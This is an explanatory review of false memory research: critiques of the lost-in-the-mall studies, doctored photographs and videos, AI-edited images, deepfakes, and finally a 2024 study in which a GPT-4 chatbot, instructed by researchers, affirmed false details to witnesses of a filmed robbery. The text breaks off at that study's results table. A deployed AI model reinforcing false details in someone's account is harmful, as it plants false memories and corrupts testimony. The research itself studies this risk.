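The reanalysis lacks a comparison with real memories. Nobody can judge whether a score of 2.7 details out of six is low without knowing how many details people recall from the real stories in their booklets. The same transcripts contain 368 real stories, so researchers could break each one into core details and count them in the same way. If people also mention fewer than half of the details of real events, the low scores would be weak evidence about whether the false memories are genuine. If they mention most of them, the critics have a stronger case.

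Neither mall experiment had a control group that heard no false story. Interviewers could ask such a group, just as persistently, about times they got lost as children. The share who remembered getting lost in a shop would indicate how many of the 43 might have been recalling something real. The misinformation effect has always been measured as a difference from a control group, but researchers studying whole events have mostly reported only the misled group's rate.

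Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on relatives. Loftus and colleagues describe a "blind implantation" method that Otgaar and others introduced in 2022. Participants go through a list of childhood events and mark the ones that happened to them. Those who say they never lost their swimming trunks later receive a list of events they supposedly reported experiencing, which includes losing their trunks. They then rate how strongly they believe and recollect each event and describe what they remember. Between 9% and 30% falsely remembered losing their trunks.

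The method is quicker than interviewing families, and it records what each person said before the suggestion. But that first answer also comes from memory, so someone might forget about the trunks while working through a long list, then really remember them on the second occasion. A false record of one's own answers is a different kind of suggestion from a parent's story, so a similar rate does not directly confirm the mall result.

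Researchers can be sure a memory is false if they suggest an event that could not have happened. In one study, 16% of people came to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland after seeing a doctored advertisement, although he is not a Disney character. Loftus and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in which 39% of children gave specific details of an alien abduction after reading a fake newspaper article. These results are strong evidence that suggestion can make people remember an event that never happened, though they may still draw on real experiences, such as shaking hands with a different character.

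Impossible events are less useful for estimating how often suggestion succeeds with ordinary events, because unusual events seem harder to plant. In 1999, Pezdek and Hodge suggested two events to children aged 5 to 12. Most children remembered neither, but far more remembered getting lost in a mall than having an enema. A low rate for an impossible event could therefore mean either that false memories are rare or that people sensibly resist strange stories. To tell which, researchers would need events as ordinary as getting lost that records can rule out, such as a visit to a shop that had not yet opened.

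Finally, future experiments should ask everyone separately whether they believe the event happened and whether they remember it. The Irish interviewers asked about belief only when people said they did not remember, because a follow-up question might have made those who said they did remember suspicious. Asking both questions about every event, real and false, would make the false one stand out less.

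## Doctored photographs and videos

In the mall experiments, people had only a relative's word that they had once got lost. A photograph looks like better evidence, since most people treat it as a record of a real event. Around 2000, psychologists began testing whether doctored images, which are real photographs or videos altered by hand to show something false, can change what people believe and remember. They have altered pictures of people's childhoods, footage of what people did earlier the same day, and photographs of public events.

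### Childhood events

Kimberley Wade and colleagues published the first of these experiments, conducted in New Zealand, in 2002. Their participants were 20 students aged 18 to 28. A relative of each student secretly supplied childhood photographs and confirmed that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon. The researchers used Photoshop to paste the student as a child, with at least one family member, into the basket of a balloon. The student then received a booklet with this picture and three genuine photographs of events such as birthday parties and holidays.

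An interviewer met each student three times over 7 to 16 days and asked for everything they could remember about each picture. When students could not remember an event, the interviewer said that this was common and led them through guided imagery, in which they closed their eyes, pictured themselves back in the balloon, and thought about who was with them and what they saw over the side. Between interviews, students spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

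| What students reported about the balloon ride | After the first interview | After the third interview |
|---|---|---|
| Clear memory | 1 | 4 |
| Partial memory | 6 | 6 |
| Images, but not described as memories | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 10 | 5 |

Later writers quote a false memory rate of 50% for this experiment, a figure that combines the four of 20 students who had clear memories with the six who had partial ones. Students had a partial memory if they consistently added details, such as how they felt or who was there, without reporting a memory of the ride itself. On average, these students were 25% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 67% for students with clear memories. Students were 91% confident about real events that they recalled.

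Nobody remembered the ride on first seeing the picture. At the first interview, one student said they had never thought they had been in a balloon. By the third, the student was fairly certain that the ride took place at a local school, cost about $10 and went up about 20 metres, and that their mother was on the ground taking a photo. The student may have inferred that last detail, since someone must have taken the picture.

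The experiment had no group that did the imagery exercises without the photograph, so it can't show how much the photograph added. Imagery can increase false recollections without any picture. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, lists an experiment by Hyman and Pentland in which students were told that they had once spilt a punch bowl at a wedding. Some false recollection was reported by 12% of those who only thought about the event and 36% of those who imagined it. In Norway, Johnson and others (2023) showed people edited pictures of themselves on a Viking ship ride, and Loftus and colleagues describe the result as similar to the New Zealand one.

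The relatives in the balloon study could have been wrong about the ride, though they were less likely to be wrong about that than about whether a child had once been lost in a shop. The Bugs Bunny experiment avoids this problem, since nobody could have met Bugs Bunny at a Disney park. In *Make My Memory* (2002), Kathryn Braun, Rhiannon Ellis and Elizabeth Loftus first showed people a Disney advertisement suggesting that they had shaken hands with Mickey Mouse as children. They became more confident than a control group that this had happened. But some of them probably had met Mickey, and the advertisement might have revived a real memory.

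A second experiment therefore used characters that the participants could not have met as children, Bugs Bunny and Ariel from *The Little Mermaid*. Bonsor, in *Reconstructive Memory Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, reports that confidence rose in 78% of those who saw the Bugs advertisement, 76% of those who saw the Ariel one and 62% of the control group. Most people's confidence would apparently have risen anyway, so the false advertisements account for only about 15 percentage points of each advertisement group's figure.

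The better-known figure for this study, 16%, is the share of the Bugs group who later thought they had met the rabbit, according to the University of Washington's *I tawt I taw a bunny wabbit at Disneyland* (2001). These people believed they had met him but didn't necessarily remember it. In a follow-up with 120 people in four groups, about a third of those who read the Bugs advertisement said they remembered or knew that they had met him, which again combines memory and belief. The advertisements paired a picture of a character with a story about the reader's childhood, but didn't show the reader, so they resemble the written suggestions of the mall experiments as much as they resemble the balloon picture.

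### Something the viewer did that day

People are often unsure about their early childhood, but Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, used an event only a few hours old. Thirty students at the University of Warwick answered 15 quiz questions on a computer and bet fake money on each answer while a camera filmed them. A green tick meant they should take money from a pile called the bank, and a red cross meant they should pay money back. The researchers then chose 10 to 20 seconds of film in which the student had answered correctly and replaced the green tick on the screen with a red cross, so that the student seemed to be taking money after a wrong answer.

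When the students returned, the experimenter accused them of this and said the video showed it. Half of them also watched the doctored clip. The experimenter asked everyone to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 fee. Anyone who refused would have to see the professor in charge, who would decide about the payment. Afterwards, a woman posing as another participant chatted with each student in a waiting room while a hidden recorder ran. Two observers who didn't know which students had watched a clip read the transcripts and judged whether each student believed the accusation.

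Students had answered about 10 of the 15 questions wrongly, so a single mistake was fairly plausible. In a second experiment, Nash and Wade accused 30 other students of taking money on three occasions. Twenty volunteers had rated this much less plausible than one mistake (1.75 versus 3.30 out of 7). Each row of the table describes 15 students.

| Accusation | Evidence | Signed | Said they might have done it | Said they had done it |
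|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occasion | Heard about a video | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| One occasion | Watched the video | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Three occasions | Heard about a video | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Three occasions | Watched the video | 14 | 2 | 11 |

The signatures are weak evidence of belief, because nearly everyone signed and refusing meant an awkward meeting. The waiting-room conversations are better evidence, since the students had no reason to please a stranger. Across both experiments, 21 of the 30 students who watched a clip told the stranger they had taken the money, compared with 11 of the 30 who had only heard that one existed. Most of that difference comes from the second experiment. When the accusation became harder to believe, far fewer students accepted it on the experimenter's word, but those who saw the clip accepted it as readily as before. Each group had only 15 people, so this pattern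 needs confirming.

Neither experiment measured memory, and a student could believe they had taken the money without remembering it. One who had watched the clip admitted taking it but, when the woman asked whether they remembered doing so, answered, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Only three of the 30 students who saw a clip described how they had come to take the money, and another four speculated about it. Nash and Wade also had no group that was accused without any mention of a video, so they could not say how much of the belief came from the accusation itself.

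Two follow-ups published in 2009 tested memory directly. Nash, Wade and Brewer filmed people copying simple actions performed by a research assistant. Two days later, they watched clips that included actions they had neither seen nor performed, and then took a memory test. Nash, Wade and Lindsay combined doctored clips with instructions to imagine performing the actions. According to Loftus and colleagues, these experiments showed that doctored video can distort memory as well as belief, especially when the participant appears in it beside an experimenter. Doctored images can also affect what people say about others. Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* cites research in which people informed on innocent peers after seeing such images.

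### Public events

Most people know public events only through the media, so they may have no first-hand memory to check an altered news photograph against. For *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) altered photographs of two protests. They added large crowds to both sides of the well-known image of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. They also added riot police and a menacing, masked protester to a picture of a peaceful march against the Iraq war in Rome in 2003.

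In the first experiment in *Changing history* (Sacchi et al., 2007), 187 Italian students saw pictures of both events, each in its original or doctored version, and then answered questions from memory. Those who had seen the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many people took part. Of those who had seen the doctored Rome picture, 67% said that people were injured, compared with 34% of those who had seen the original. This group also reported more physical confrontation and property damage. A second experiment with 112 people aged 50 to 84 gave similar results, and those who saw the doctored Rome picture were less willing to join a similar protest.

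UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) reported that people remembered the events as bigger and more violent. More precisely, they remembered the Beijing protest as bigger and the Rome protest as more violent. The doctored Beijing picture didn't change how violent people thought that protest was, perhaps because they already knew how it ended.

Sacchi and colleagues had a comparison group, and the 33-point difference is large. But the students answered the questions shortly after seeing the picture, and many may have known little about the Rome march. Someone who has just seen riot police facing masked protesters may reasonably conclude that people got hurt, without remembering anything. A third of those who saw the peaceful picture also reported injuries, which suggests that many people were guessing. Only 52% of the students who saw the doctored Rome picture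 said the event was highly familiar, compared with 74% of those who saw the original. The doctored picture didn't quite match what they knew, but it still changed their answers.

Nash found much weaker effects using the same method in Britain. In the first of three experiments, 67 people saw a genuine photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. Another 65 saw a version in which a graphic artist had added riot police and protest placards, and the cheerful runner looked worried. The groups differed on three of the nine questions, with people who saw the doctored picture thinking that more of the spectators were protesters, that the event went less smoothly and that the police had less control of the crowd. The groups did not differ in their estimates of arrests, injuries and violence. The other two experiments, which used photographs of the 2011 royal wedding, also found small effects on some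 answers. Nash describes the results as changes in belief.

Researchers have also invented entire events. Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013), in *False memories of fabricated political events*, analysed a survey of 5,269 readers that the online magazine *Slate* ran in 2010. Each reader saw three real political events and one of five false ones, all with a photograph and a caption. For each event, readers could say that they remembered seeing it, remembered it happening but not seeing it, didn't remember it, or remembered it differently.

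| False event | Said they remembered it | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to the preacher Jeremiah Wright | 68% | The picture came from a Republican advertisement |
| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning Cheney's lesbian daughter | 65% | They discussed the subject politely |
| Obama shakes hands with the president of Iran | 47% | There is no record that they ever met |
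| Senator Joe Lieberman votes to convict Bill Clinton | 40% | Lieberman voted "not guilty" |
| George W. Bush entertains a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina | 31% | Bush was at the White House |

Overall, 50% of readers said they remembered the false event and 27% said they remembered seeing it. The two events with the highest rates were also the closest to real ones, and the other three averaged 39%. A reader who had seen the Republican advertisement and forgotten who paid for it could easily remember it as Clinton's, which is an ordinary source monitoring error.

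Some readers may have claimed to remember an event to seem well informed. When readers were told that one of the four events was false and asked to pick it out, 63% chose correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Among those who had said they remembered the false event, 53% chose correctly. The remaining 1,256 people, or 24% of the sample, had said they remembered the event and still did not identify it as false. Readers who recalled more of the real events were also more likely to "remember" the false one. They may have known more about politics, which gave them more material for a false memory, or they may just have said yes more readily.

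Political views made a difference for two events. The odds of remembering Bush's holiday were 3.2 times as high for liberals as for conservatives, and the odds of remembering seeing Obama's handshake were 1.9 times as high for conservatives as for liberals. Only 285 of the readers called themselves conservative, fewer than 60 for each event, so these ratios are imprecise. In a follow-up, Frenda and colleagues asked 205 other people how much they approved of the politicians' parties and of what the politicians did in four of the false events. People found an event more realistic and easier to imagine when the two opinions matched, as when they disapproved of both the party and the action.

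The survey can't show what the pictures contributed, because nobody read the captions without them. The picture of the Cheney debate was genuine and only its caption was false, yet that event had the second-highest rate. Readers may have accepted the false events because they trusted the captions or *Slate*.

### Memory, belief and comparison groups

The experiments measured different things, and their comparison groups answer different questions.

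| Experiment | What participants reported | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon ride | Memory, and confidence that it happened | None |
| Disneyland advertisements | Mainly confidence that it happened | People who saw no false suggestion |
| Quiz with fake money | Confession and belief | People who only heard about a video |
| Copied actions (Nash, Wade and Brewer) | Belief and memory | People who saw other kinds of clip |
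| Protest photographs | Answers about the event, and attitudes | People who saw the genuine picture |
| Invented political events | Memory of seeing the event or of its happening | None |

The two studies best known for producing memories of whole events, the balloon ride and the *Slate* survey, had no comparison group. Most of the others had one, but they measured belief or asked questions that people could answer by inference. The experiments with copied actions are the exception, but they concern small acts such as a gesture. The evidence that doctored images change what people believe is therefore stronger than the evidence that the images create memories on their own.

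### Do pictures mislead more than words?

The theories give reasons to expect either answer, as the screwdriver example showed. Wade and others also thought people might notice that a picture was doctored, for instance by recognising the image of their father from another photograph.

In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005), Garry and Wade gave some people a doctored photograph of a childhood balloon ride and others a short written account of the same ride, then asked all of them to try to remember it. The written account produced more false memories, probably because readers could imagine a ride that suited their own childhood.

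A picture can strengthen a claim even if it is weaker than a description when it stands alone. This result therefore need not conflict with the quiz experiments, in which seeing a video convinced more people than hearing about one. Everyone in those experiments heard the accusation, and the video was added to it, whereas Garry and Wade gave people the picture instead of the words. Wade, Garry, Nash and Harper (2010) gave people both a written description and a doctored photograph of the balloon ride, in varying order. Those who read the description first reported more false images and memories.

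Real photographs can also strengthen a false story. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay and others asked 45 undergraduates to try to remember three events from their schooldays, two of which were real. The false one was a prank in which they put Slime, a green toy, in a teacher's desk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past*. Twenty-three of the students, chosen at random, also received their class photographs from those years. They were far more likely to report a false memory, and Strange, Garry and colleagues put the rate after a week at twice that of students without a photograph. The photographs were unaltered and didn't show the prank, but they included the teacher and classmates, which would have made the scene easier to imagine.

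The same thing happens with news. Frenda and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people read a report about a hurricane. Those who also saw a photograph of the damage were more likely to recall, wrongly, that the report had mentioned deaths and injuries. Strange and colleagues found that photographs beside headlines led people to say straight away that they remembered news events that had never happened. In their review, *When Photographs Create False Memories*, Garry and Gerrie conclude that photographs sometimes increase false memories and sometimes reduce them.

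### Why doctored images work

Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is that people accept a picture as evidence. Students looking at the false balloon picture often said something like "Well, it's a photograph, so it must have happened." Knowing that pictures are easy to fake may not prevent this. Nash and Wade questioned 66 volunteers, of whom 75% could name at least one photo- or video-editing program and half had edited images or video themselves. Yet two students who had watched the doctored clip in the second quiz experiment became suspicious, and neither suggested that it might be fake.

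A second explanation is familiarity, which may mislead people here much as it does when they meet a false detail several times. Nash, Wade and Brewer reasoned that a clip can make an action familiar without being evidence that the viewer performed it, so they tried to separate the two by showing different groups different kinds of clip. Credibility accounted for most of the clips' effect on people's beliefs, and they attributed part of the rest to familiarity. Familiarity also helps to explain why irrelevant photographs have an effect. Nash cites experiments by Newman and others in which people were more likely to judge a trivia claim true if it appeared beside a related photograph that gave no evidence for it.

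The third explanation is that a picture helps people imagine the event, which makes a source monitoring error more likely. The balloon study gives this some support. Wade and others found that, on average, fewer than 30% of the clauses in the students' descriptions contained information visible in the photograph. The students supplied most of the rest themselves, and by the third interview they were talking more about their feelings. The researchers concluded that the picture convinced students that the ride had happened, and that they then drew the content from imagination and real experiences.

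These explanations can all be true, and how much each matters probably depends on the picture. A doctored video of someone's own actions works mainly as evidence, while a class photograph is not evidence of a prank but makes one easier to imagine. In Nash's experiments with public events, doctored pictures had much the same small effects on people's beliefs even when they were obviously fake. Familiarity or imagination could explain this, but credibility cannot.

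## AI-edited pictures, generated video and deepfakes

Nash needed a graphic artist to add riot police to a photo of the Olympic torch relay. Phone users can now make a similar change in a few steps, and some cameras alter pictures on their own. Google's "Best Take" feature, for example, combines parts of several shots into one. An AI-edited image is a real photograph altered with a generative AI tool. A deepfake is AI-made video or audio of a person saying or doing something they never said or did.

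The main experiment on edited images follows the three-stage design, so the altered picture competes with a memory of the real one. Most deepfakes used in experiments show events that never happened. Participants have no original memory of these events, so researchers ask whether they claim to remember them.

### Editing pictures that people have already seen

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested 200 American adults aged 20 to 73 in the edited-image experiment reported in *Synthetic Human Memories*. The team included Loftus, and most of its members worked at the MIT Media Lab.

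Participants spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then viewed one of four versions of the set, with about 50 people assigned to each. The first group saw the same photographs again. The second saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the photographs with Photoshop's AI tools. The third saw five-second videos that Luma's Dream Machine, a tool that animates still pictures, had made from the original photographs. The fourth saw videos that the tool had made from the altered set.

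Some edits changed people, for instance a woman's expression or a runner's ethnicity. Others added a stop sign or a military vehicle, removed evidence of melting ice or changed the time of day.

Everyone then answered one question about each of the 24 original photographs. Participants saw the picture with the important detail masked and read a question such as "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The 2024 preprint of *Synthetic Human Memories* gives the results for the 12 pictures that had an altered version.

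| What people saw the second time | Wrong | Right | Unsure | Wrong answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 18.9% | 66.2% | 15.0% | 2.27 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 18.2% | 2.84 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 3.77 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 17.5% | 4.64 |

In the published paper's main result, videos of edited photographs produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the control condition. The average person gave 4.64 wrong answers out of 12 instead of 2.27, an increase of 2.4. Edited still photographs increased the number by 1.5.

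The edited photographs lowered people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the videos of those photographs lowered it by 22. These drops are about 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations, compared with an average effect of 0.735 in the fifty-year meta-analysis, so the photographs had a fairly ordinary effect and the videos a large one.

It is less certain that animating an edited picture makes it more misleading. People who saw videos of the edited pictures gave on average 0.9 more wrong answers than people who saw the stills, but the researchers do not list this among the statistically significant differences. They do report that the video group gave significantly fewer right answers (5.3 against 6.5). People who saw videos of the original photographs gave 0.6 more wrong answers than the control group, which could be due to chance.

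All four groups did about equally well on the other 12 pictures, which nobody had edited, so the groups were comparable to begin with. The video groups watched generated clips of these pictures too. If the invented movement distorted memory by itself, those groups should have done worse on these pictures, but there was no sign that they did.

Confidence in wrong answers averaged 4.54 out of 7 in the control group, 5.03 for edited photographs and 5.41 for videos made from them. The increase for edited photographs alone could be due to chance. Confidence in right answers did not differ reliably between the groups. Higher confidence in wrong answers would be expected if people mistook the edited version for the original, because control participants' errors are mostly slips and guesses, while someone who has just watched a video of a bride smiling may be quite sure that she smiled.

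The researchers also sorted nine of the edits by subject, with three pictures of each kind. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Subject of the edit | Control | Edited photographs | Videos of edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that changes to the surroundings had the strongest effect, because these changes raised errors the most in relative terms. But the control group made few errors about surroundings, which inflates the ratio. In percentage points, changes to people raised errors the most, by 26 in the video condition, compared with 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects. With three pictures of each kind, one unusually memorable photograph could reverse the order.

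Older participants made slightly fewer errors, about one fewer for every 30 years of age. Studies usually find that older adults are more prone to the misinformation effect, but the average age in this sample was 38, so few participants can have been over 65. People who knew more about AI filters, or who distrusted the media more, did not do reliably better.

### Where the extra errors come from

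The choice of control group makes the effect look larger than it is. The controls saw the original photographs twice, so they resemble the people in the 1978 sign experiments whose questionnaire mentioned the correct sign. No group saw the photographs only once, so it is unknown how much the second viewing helped. It probably helped a good deal, since the first viewing lasted only five seconds per picture.

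The results could also arise without anyone having lost a memory. Suppose that 47 in every 100 controls remember the detail. Of the other 53, 15 say they are unsure and 38 guess, half of them correctly. The group then has 66 right answers, 19 wrong and 15 unsure, which matches the real control group. Now suppose that in another group 47 also remember, but the 38 who would have guessed all go by the altered version, because it is the only one they can recall. That group has 47 right, 38 wrong and 15 unsure, which is close to the 44, 39 and 17 for the people who watched videos of edited photographs.

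McCloskey and Zaragoza made this argument about the hammer and the screwdriver, and it applies equally well to pictures. It means that a doubling of errors is not evidence that the edited pictures erased any memories. It doesn't prove that every memory survived, since other combinations of memory loss and guessing would also fit the figures.

Relying on the altered version can be sensible. The researchers told participants that they would see a set of pictures, then "filtered" versions, and would then give feedback on the filter. The second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image". Many filters brighten a photograph without changing its contents, so someone who can't recall whether the bride was smiling might trust the enhanced copy.

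The label makes it less likely that the effect came from people remembering the original but trusting the second version more. Someone who clearly remembers an unsmiling bride has little reason to trust an enhanced copy over their own memory. All four groups, including the controls, saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether labels reduce the effect.

Some people may have remembered both brides but forgotten which came first. Asking about "the original picture" is a kind of source question, which should help less when both versions are pictures. The errors are consistent with that, but the three answer options don't distinguish people who confused the two versions from those who filled a gap in their memory or agreed because they thought the researchers expected it.

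Separating them would take other tests. A modified test could ask people to choose between the unsmiling bride and a bride in tears. A second question could ask whether the smile was in the first set, the second set, both or neither.

The experiment's timing is another limit. Pataranutaporn and colleagues are concerned about a person who looks back at an edited photograph long afterwards, having forgotten the edit. Their experiment took minutes, and the test came right after the altered pictures, when participants' memories of these were fresher than their memories of the originals. Over months, people might forget the altered version along with everything else, or they might forget the label but remember the picture.

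The experiment had no group that saw hand-edited pictures and none that read a false sentence about the photographs. It therefore shows that AI-edited images mislead people about details, but not that they do so more effectively than older methods. Researchers have compared synthetic media with words mainly in studies of deepfakes.

### Deepfakes of things that never happened

Gillian Murphy, who led the Irish replication of the mall experiment, has also led several experiments on deepfakes. In two of them, published in 2021 as *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn showed 682 people fake news stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. People rated the deepfakes as convincing, dangerous and unethical, and some reported remembering the invented events. But the videos did not reliably produce more false memories than the simpler formats.

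The effect may have depended on the story. According to student notes on the first experiment, 1cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results*, people were more likely to "remember" a story about *The Shining* if either a photograph or a deepfake video accompanied it. Neither made a difference for a story about Barack Obama, which more people recognised as fake.

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told participants that the study was about opinions of recent film remakes. Each participant read about six remakes, four real and two invented. Three were described only in a short text, such as one stating that Will Smith had starred in a 2008 remake of *The Matrix*. The other three also came with a short clip. For the invented films, the clips were deepfakes made by YouTube and Reddit users, who had put the supposed star's face on the original actor's body.

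Face swaps of this kind usually involved two neural networks, one that generated fakes and one that classified footage as real or fake. Training used the second network's classifications to improve the first, until the second could no longer distinguish the fakes from real footage.

Of the 570 people who finished the survey, the researchers removed 111 who had not watched the videos, 20 who had looked up or asked for answers, and three who were under 18. That left 436, with an average age of 25.

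| Invented remake | "Remembered" with deepfake | "Remembered" with text only | How convincing people later found the deepfake (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% | 62 |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39% | 45% | 50 |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% | 72 |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% | 70 |

The averages are 49% with a deepfake and 49.5% with text. Each film had roughly 110 people per format, so a gap under about 13 points for any one film could be due to chance. Pooling the films narrows that margin to about 7 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for deepfakes but could have missed a small one.

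Nearly half of the participants "remembered" a nonexistent film, but that figure rests on a broad definition of memory. People counted as remembering a remake if they said they had seen it, had seen clips or trailers, or had only heard of it. The calculation excluded people who were unsure. Someone who vaguely thinks they have heard of a Will Smith *Matrix* holds a belief, but may not recollect anything. Some of those who said they had seen clips may even have been right, since the deepfakes were already circulating online.

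The results for real remakes help in judging these figures. Only 43% of people who read about the remake of *Total Recall*, and 49% of those who saw a clip, said they knew of it. The rates for the invented remakes of *The Matrix*, *The Shining* and *Indiana Jones* were close to these. Either people falsely remembered the invented films about as often as others truly remembered a lesser-known one, or a good share of the answers in both cases reflect a willingness to say yes to a plausible title. It is hard to know which without a group that was asked about remakes nobody had described to them.

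Some people gave more than a vague yes. Of those who "remembered" the *Captain Marvel* remake, 41% remembered it as better than the original, compared with 9% to 13% for the other three films.

Participants also rated how likely each film was to be real, after learning that some were not. Clips raised the average rating for real films from 62 to 71 out of 100. Deepfakes made no difference to the rating for invented films, which averaged 29 with a deepfake and 30 with text, perhaps because people who were now suspicious could see what was wrong with the fake clips.

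In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of politicians quickly with easily available online tools. They then compared the videos with synthetic audio and text in a study of 443 people. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, each participant saw one fabricated story between two true ones. After each story, participants reported whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them.

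The deepfakes planted false memories of made-up scandals, and in some cases they lowered people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. They were not consistently more effective than text. The student's videos show that making a usable deepfake takes little skill, but it is unclear whether an expert's would have outperformed text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception.

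The Journal, an Irish news site, reported similar results from an experiment with deepfakes of three party leaders, Simon Harris, Micheál Martin and Mary Lou McDonald, making damaging remarks about housing. People claimed to remember the story 23% of the time after a deepfake and 22% after text. Voting intention fell by 4% after the deepfake and by 13% after the text. This may be the same research as the 2025 paper, so the two reports may not be separate evidence.

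Loftus and colleagues describe another experiment, from Noor's 2025 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine. Noor made a deepfake of Kim Kardashian marketing edible underwear, showed it to hundreds of people, and found that participants later claimed to remember Kardashian's involvement with the product. The review gives no percentage or comparison with text.

It is also unclear whether Noor's result shows false memory. A person who watches a video of Kardashian selling underwear and later remembers that she sold underwear has remembered the video correctly but drawn a false conclusion from it. That mistake is serious if the subject is a politician, but it becomes a memory error when the person thinks they knew about the product before the experiment or remembers learning about it somewhere else. According to the 1cademy notes, Murphy and Flynn's participants reported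 how well they remembered hearing about each event beforehand, which comes closer to testing for this kind of error.

### Does synthetic video mislead more than words?

The source monitoring account predicts that doctored video will mislead people more than words do, and in some experiments it has. Besides the quiz study, Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Wade and others in which some participants saw a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task. Those who saw it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as those who had only heard that the video existed.

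The advantage mostly disappears in the deepfake experiments, which compared video with text telling the same story. The film study found almost identical rates, the political study found no consistent difference, and Murphy and Flynn found no reliable one. Each study could have missed a small effect, but the average difference in the film study was slightly in the opposite direction. Loftus and colleagues, reviewing this work, conclude that the potential of deepfakes to create false memories "might not be 'greater' in magnitude" than that of a convincing narrative or photo.

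Murphy and colleagues favour the explanation that Garry and Wade gave for their balloon experiment, that readers have to imagine the scene for themselves. But the participants who watched the film clips were also given a text. A simpler possibility is that the text had already produced most of the effect, since someone who accepts from one sentence that Chris Pratt played Indiana Jones would be little more convinced by seeing it.

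The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of events. In the quiz and gambling studies, the video showed something that had supposedly happened in front of the participant, so a clip of them taking money served as evidence of their own actions. In the deepfake studies, people judged public events or films, which they would normally know about only second-hand, and a trailer does not provide that kind of evidence.

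The edited-image experiment fits neither group. It tested memories of something people had seen and found a clear effect, but it compared the edited pictures only with other pictures. None of these studies compared a generated video of a scene people had witnessed with a sentence making the same false claim about it. This comparison matters most for eyewitnesses, and it is where the source monitoring account makes video most likely to mislead people more than text does.

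All of this evidence comes from tools that are now old. Online hobbyists, a first-year student and an image-to-video model from 2024 made the clips. Press accounts still rely on the same studies. For example, *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, October 2026) describes the MIT experiment and the 2025 political one. Video generators have since improved a great deal, and viewers who noticed flaws in the earlier fakes might not notice any now.

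In the film study, more convincing deepfakes did not clearly do better relative to text, as they should have if poor quality had been limiting their effect. The *Matrix* deepfake was the least convincing and did 6 points worse than text, which fits that explanation, but the *Indiana Jones* one was the most convincing and still did 2 points worse. Four films are too few to reveal a modest trend, and participants rated the clips only after learning that they were fake. Nash's doctored news photographs also suggest that quality matters little, since obvious fakes had much the same small effects as believable ones.

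On present evidence, synthetic video can plant false memories and false beliefs about public events at about the same rate as a few sentences of text. Video seems unlikely to have a large advantage over text for stories that people would readily believe anyway, but it may have one for claims that few would accept on someone's word, like the less plausible accusation in the quiz study. Murphy and Flynn's first experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the video helped the more believable story but did not help the less believable one.

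## AI interviewers and AI-written summaries

AI systems can also mislead people with text alone. A chatbot can ask a witness leading questions, and a program can write an inaccurate account of something the reader saw. Memory researchers have used leading questions and inaccurate accounts since the 1970s, but many people now read machine-written accounts of their own experiences. Software summarises meetings they attended. In several American states it also turns the sound from police body cameras into draft reports, which officers then file, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

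### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which presupposed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned a robber's tattoo that did not exist. The other 50, the control group, answered no questions at this stage.

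Three groups answered the same questions in different ways. One group of 50 filled in a written form. Another answered a chatbot, introduced as an AI police chatbot, that followed a fixed script. The third answered a chatbot running on GPT-4, a large language model, which also commented on the answers. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to describe an answer as consistent with the evidence if it was correct or if it accepted one of the false details. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot agreed that there was a camera and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records. That participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

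A few minutes later, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory if the detail was false. A week later, 194 people answered the same questions again.

| Group | False details accepted within minutes | False details accepted after a week |
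|---|---|---|
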